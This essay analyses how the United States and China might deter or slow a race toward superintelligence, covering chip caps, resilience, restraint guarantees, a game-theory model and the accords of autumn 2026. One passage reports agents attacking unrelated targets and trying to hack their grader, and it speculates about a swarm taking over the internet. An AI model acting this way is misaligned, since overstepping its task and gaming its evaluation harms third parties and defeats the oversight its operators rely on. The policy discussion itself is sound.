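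Suppose a dangerous project needs a million chips, an agreement allows each country 200,000, and a country that breaks the agreement can add 50,000 a month. That country would need 16 months to collect the rest, and a rival that is counting chips could use those months to respond. Better software would shorten this warning time. If the number of chips needed halved every year, the country would have enough after a little over eight months.

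Such a limit would delay some of AI's benefits, and it would be hard to set because companies already own huge numbers of chips. A low limit would force them to switch off chips they have paid for, while a high one would let them continue as before. Companies would more easily accept a limit on the size of each training run, but by Kaplan's figures, one set at 10^26 operations would not have covered most of the Claude models released in 2026.

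The United States already limits China's access to chips without limiting its own. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Such controls can slow China and lengthen its breakout time. But they also widen the gap China expects to face, and in Powell's model a wider expected gap is a reason to attack early.

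### Surviving an attack

Two RAND proposals focus on making an attack less damaging. Frelinger and Mueller call theirs the AGI Rideout strategy. In nuclear strategy, to "ride out" an attack means to absorb it and still be able to respond. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering a rival's AI-enabled weapons as those weapons change. The strategy is meant to avoid a disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, and to leave leaders with as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it.

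Resilience can deter an attack as well as limit the damage. Suppose the United States leads China by six months and an attack would stop American AI research for a year. The attack would put China six months ahead. If spare data centres let the research continue at 60% of its usual speed, the United States would lose only 4.8 months and keep a small lead. An attacker that expected this result would have much less reason to strike.

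In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr proposes a Resilient Equilibrium with four elements. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would improve its intelligence on foreign AI, including its ability to trace attacks, and it would keep investing so that it never fell decisively behind. The last and most important element is resilience across society. Besides protecting data centres, the country would defend its infrastructure, greatly improve its computer security, train the public, and practise running essential services when some of their equipment has failed.

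Mazarr puts resilience first because he expects AI to cause a series of separate dangers more than a single sudden shift in power. Someone might use AI to design a lethal pathogen or attack infrastructure, or a model might cause serious harm without anyone telling it to. Sabotaging a rival's data centres would do little against any of these. The AI-assisted break-ins of autumn 2026 fit his expectation so far. Brian Jackson, another RAND researcher, also wants resilience at the core of national AI strategy (*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, 2026).

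Neither proposal would stop a rival from building superintelligence. If that gave the rival a decisive strategic advantage, spare data centres would not save the country that had fallen behind. Mazarr concedes that his calm assessment could change if a single profound threshold appeared and a country suddenly faced strategic defeat. His third element may also lead a rival to speed up, because a country that invests heavily to avoid falling behind looks much like one that is trying to win.

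Resilience still has an advantage over the other proposals because a government can start building it without its rival's consent and without knowing how close the rival is to a breakthrough. Better computer security and backup sites are worth having whether AI advances slowly or quickly. They also help deny an attacker success, which is one requirement of deterrence, but someone still has to decide which acts to deter and how to detect them.

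### Promising not to use an advantage

Another way to need deterrence less is to give a rival less reason to attack. Patell and Guest propose that the United States show restraint by convincing other countries that it would not threaten their survival even if AI made that easy. They argue that this would serve American interests, since even a war the United States won would probably do it severe harm. They note that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to favor stability over the ability to win.

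The promise is hard to make believable before a large shift in power. States often make promises believable with costly signals, which are actions that a state with other intentions would be reluctant to take. For example, mobilising troops during a crisis costs money and shows that a government cares about the outcome. Another method is "tying hands", in which a government arranges to face consequences later if it breaks its word. For instance, it might make a public promise so that voters and foreign governments would hold it to account.

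Such a promise is credible only if a country would lose more than it gained by breaking it. Suppose the reputation the United States would lose by breaking its promise is worth 5, and dominating a rival is worth 2. The promise then protects the rival. If AI raises the value of domination to 100, an aggressive government would still make the promise, but break it once it was strong enough. Reputation also matters less to a country that no longer needs anyone's cooperation, and American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary.

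Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A rival also has to consider that leaders or intentions could change, and it may think this more likely once total dominance is within reach.

Their alternative is a foreclosure guarantee, an action after which the United States would find it very difficult or impossible to threaten another country's survival. American leaders' sincerity would then no longer matter. The measures they examine for showing restraint include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the document that governs a model's behaviour and using hardware to prevent AI systems from having certain capabilities. Other measures would change who in government may use these systems and how. Some of the more effective mechanisms may depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

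Written rules alone would not be a guarantee, because whoever controls a model can usually retrain it. A rival would need to know that the restriction applied to every copy and that nobody could remove it, which again raises the problem of inspecting another country's laboratories.

But a promise of restraint doesn't have to be completely convincing. Suppose a rival will attack only if it sees more than a 20% chance that the United States will use AI to destroy its government. If it puts the chance of a decisive American advantage at 25%, it will hold back as long as it thinks Washington would be less than 80% likely to use that advantage. If AI progress raises the rival's estimate of the chance of an advantage to 80%, it will hold back only if it thinks Washington would be less than 25% likely to use it. So the promise has to become far more convincing just when the growing prize makes it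 harder to believe. This is a reason to start early, while rivals are still unsure that a decisive advantage is possible.

The promise also doesn't have to last forever. A rival that expects to catch up in five years only has to believe it will be safe until then. Restraint can help deterrence by reassuring the rival that it won't be worse off for holding back, but it can't replace the ability to respond if the rival attacks anyway.

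### Why a mutual slowdown is hard

If two countries both think a race is dangerous, they could agree to slow down. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) uses a simple game to show why they might not. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to safety, without knowing the other's choice. The country that develops AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance is x, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c to reflect the added risk of accidents, misuse and war.

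A country that accelerates while its rival holds back raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B) on average, but it also brings on the cost c. If its rival is already accelerating, both countries will pay c whatever it does, so it always gains by accelerating too. Accelerating is therefore the better choice in every case if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

With invented values of A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2, the left side is 24. The table gives a country's average payoff for two levels of risk.

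| What the countries do | Payoff if c = 10 | Payoff if c = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 74 | 44 |
| It holds back alone | 26 | −4 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 20 |

At the lower risk, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating no matter what the other does, so both end up with 50 when they could have had 60 by holding back. At the higher risk, they are in a coordination game. Each prefers to hold back if it is sure its rival will, but will accelerate if it expects its rival to.

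How sure it has to be follows from the same payoffs. If r is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is better when

r > (0.5 − x)(A − B) / c.

At the higher risk, a country must be more than 60% sure (24/40) that its rival will hold back before it will hold back too. Verification can change its decision, because a country that is only 50% sure will race, but inspections might make it 90% sure.

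At the lower risk, better information about the rival's choice would not be enough, since a country would want to accelerate even if it were certain that its rival was holding back. Verification could still help if inspectors noticed an acceleration early enough for the other country to speed up too, because the cheat would then gain a smaller lead. Raising x from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts the gain from 24 to 8, which is less than the cost of 10, so the dilemma becomes a coordination game.

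Abraham and colleagues also model a race in which the countries invest round after round. AGI fails to arrive in any given round with probability p. Until it does, each country earns C per round if both hold back, and a country that accelerates alone earns F. If each country has to choose one pace and keep to it, holding back is stable when

((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

With the lower-risk figures, the second bracket is 14. C then has to exceed F by only about 0.7 if AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in each round, but by 14 if the chance is 50%. A slowdown is therefore easier to sustain while AGI is still far away.

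This version requires a cautious country to earn more in the meantime than one that accelerates alone, which is a weak point because faster companies in the AI industry usually sell more. The requirement is easier to meet if countries can punish cheating. Under one such strategy, both countries race permanently once either accelerates. If AGI is far enough away, both then only need to earn more by holding back than by racing together. Punishment also depends on verification, because a country can't punish an acceleration it hasn't detected.

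The model has only two countries, and it assumes that both governments can direct their companies and that they see the same risks and rewards. The assumption that they see the same risks and rewards looks doubtful for the United States and China. In September 2026, President Trump said that AI would have a winner and a loser and that "you're probably not going to have a second place", as IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* reports. In the model's terms, he thinks B is close to zero, which makes the gain from racing as large as possible. Chinese officials, according to Mazarr, see a more gradual competition in which coming second is less damaging. The two governments could therefore see different payoffs, and even perfect evidence of Chinese caution might not persuade Washington to slow down.

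### The slowdown proposals of autumn 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. The damage was small, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

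He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of continuing access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes cooperation difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, including China. Anthropic committed to the first step and has since begun working with embedded evaluators.

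Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. That time would also help deterrence, because if the full automation of AI research came in 2028 or 2029 instead of 2027, governments would have time to define a red line and start a register of chips. But inspections inside data centres would probably take until mid-2029 at the earliest, so even two extra years might not be enough for them.

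The leading companies could gain that much time on their own only if China stayed behind. Amodei says a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports tighter chip controls and stronger protection against model theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The best Chinese open models are only months behind, so a slowdown without China would have to be short unless those controls worked very well.

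Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that industry rivals Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported the plan. Trump rejected it, and the Chinese response was to call it a "Cold War playbook". Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep American dominance. The Chinese objection has some force, because Amodei wanted China to cooperate while the United States kept its lead through export controls, which would leave China with less of the benefit.

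In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company could gain from rules that slow everyone down. That is a good reason for governments to set the limits, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary.

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safeguards. It asks companies to control and monitor their models, check those controls internally, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of the board oversee the process. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". The accord sets no limit on the pace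 of research. The outside auditors might learn how much of a company's research is done by AI, which a foreign government would want to know, but they report to the company's board.

The follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), came out in November and outlined a possible law. Its five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. Amodei still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. Of these proposals, the speed limit comes closest to a red line, since it targets much the same event as Hendrycks and Khoja's line at intelligence recursion. But a purely American law would not restrict Chinese companies or prove to Beijing that American companies were obeying it.

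### What governments agreed

None of the agreements between governments in autumn 2026 yet meets a requirement of deterrence in practice. A communication channel between the United States and China comes closest, because deterrence depends on each side understanding what the other is doing.

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up the AI communication channel at their Washington summit in September. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which also announced a US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue on risks and benefits, with its next exchange due by November. The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name can mislead. The fact sheet did not commit either country to limiting its AI research. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep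 the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release. He said they had agreed on the incident channel, but VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he did not say whether it was working.

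Once the channel works, it could reduce the time needed to assess a suspicious event. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese network by accident, Washington could say so within hours, whereas Chinese analysts might otherwise need weeks to rule out an attack. Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe the explanation. The channel would be much less useful for discovering a secret breakthrough, because a government hiding one has no reason to report it.

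The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported more generally that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control. The understanding could reduce the risk of a war started by automated weapons if both armed forces follow it. But it restricts only how the armed forces use AI, not what companies in either country develop, and neither government has explained how the other could check that it is being followed.

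The disputes over chips continued. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two leaders expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, which will give them another chance to agree on limits.

One of two wider initiatives that followed the Washington summit was the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed on 9 November. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. The call therefore can't serve as a red line between the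 United States and China, the two countries most likely to need one.

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Independent oversight could eventually provide the monitoring that deterrence needs. His timetable is very ambitious for the UN, whose members took 17 years to agree on voluntary norms for cyberspace. Even if governments met his deadline of November 2027, they would still have to appoint inspectors and negotiate access to data centres, and by then AI may already have overtaken the best human AI researchers.
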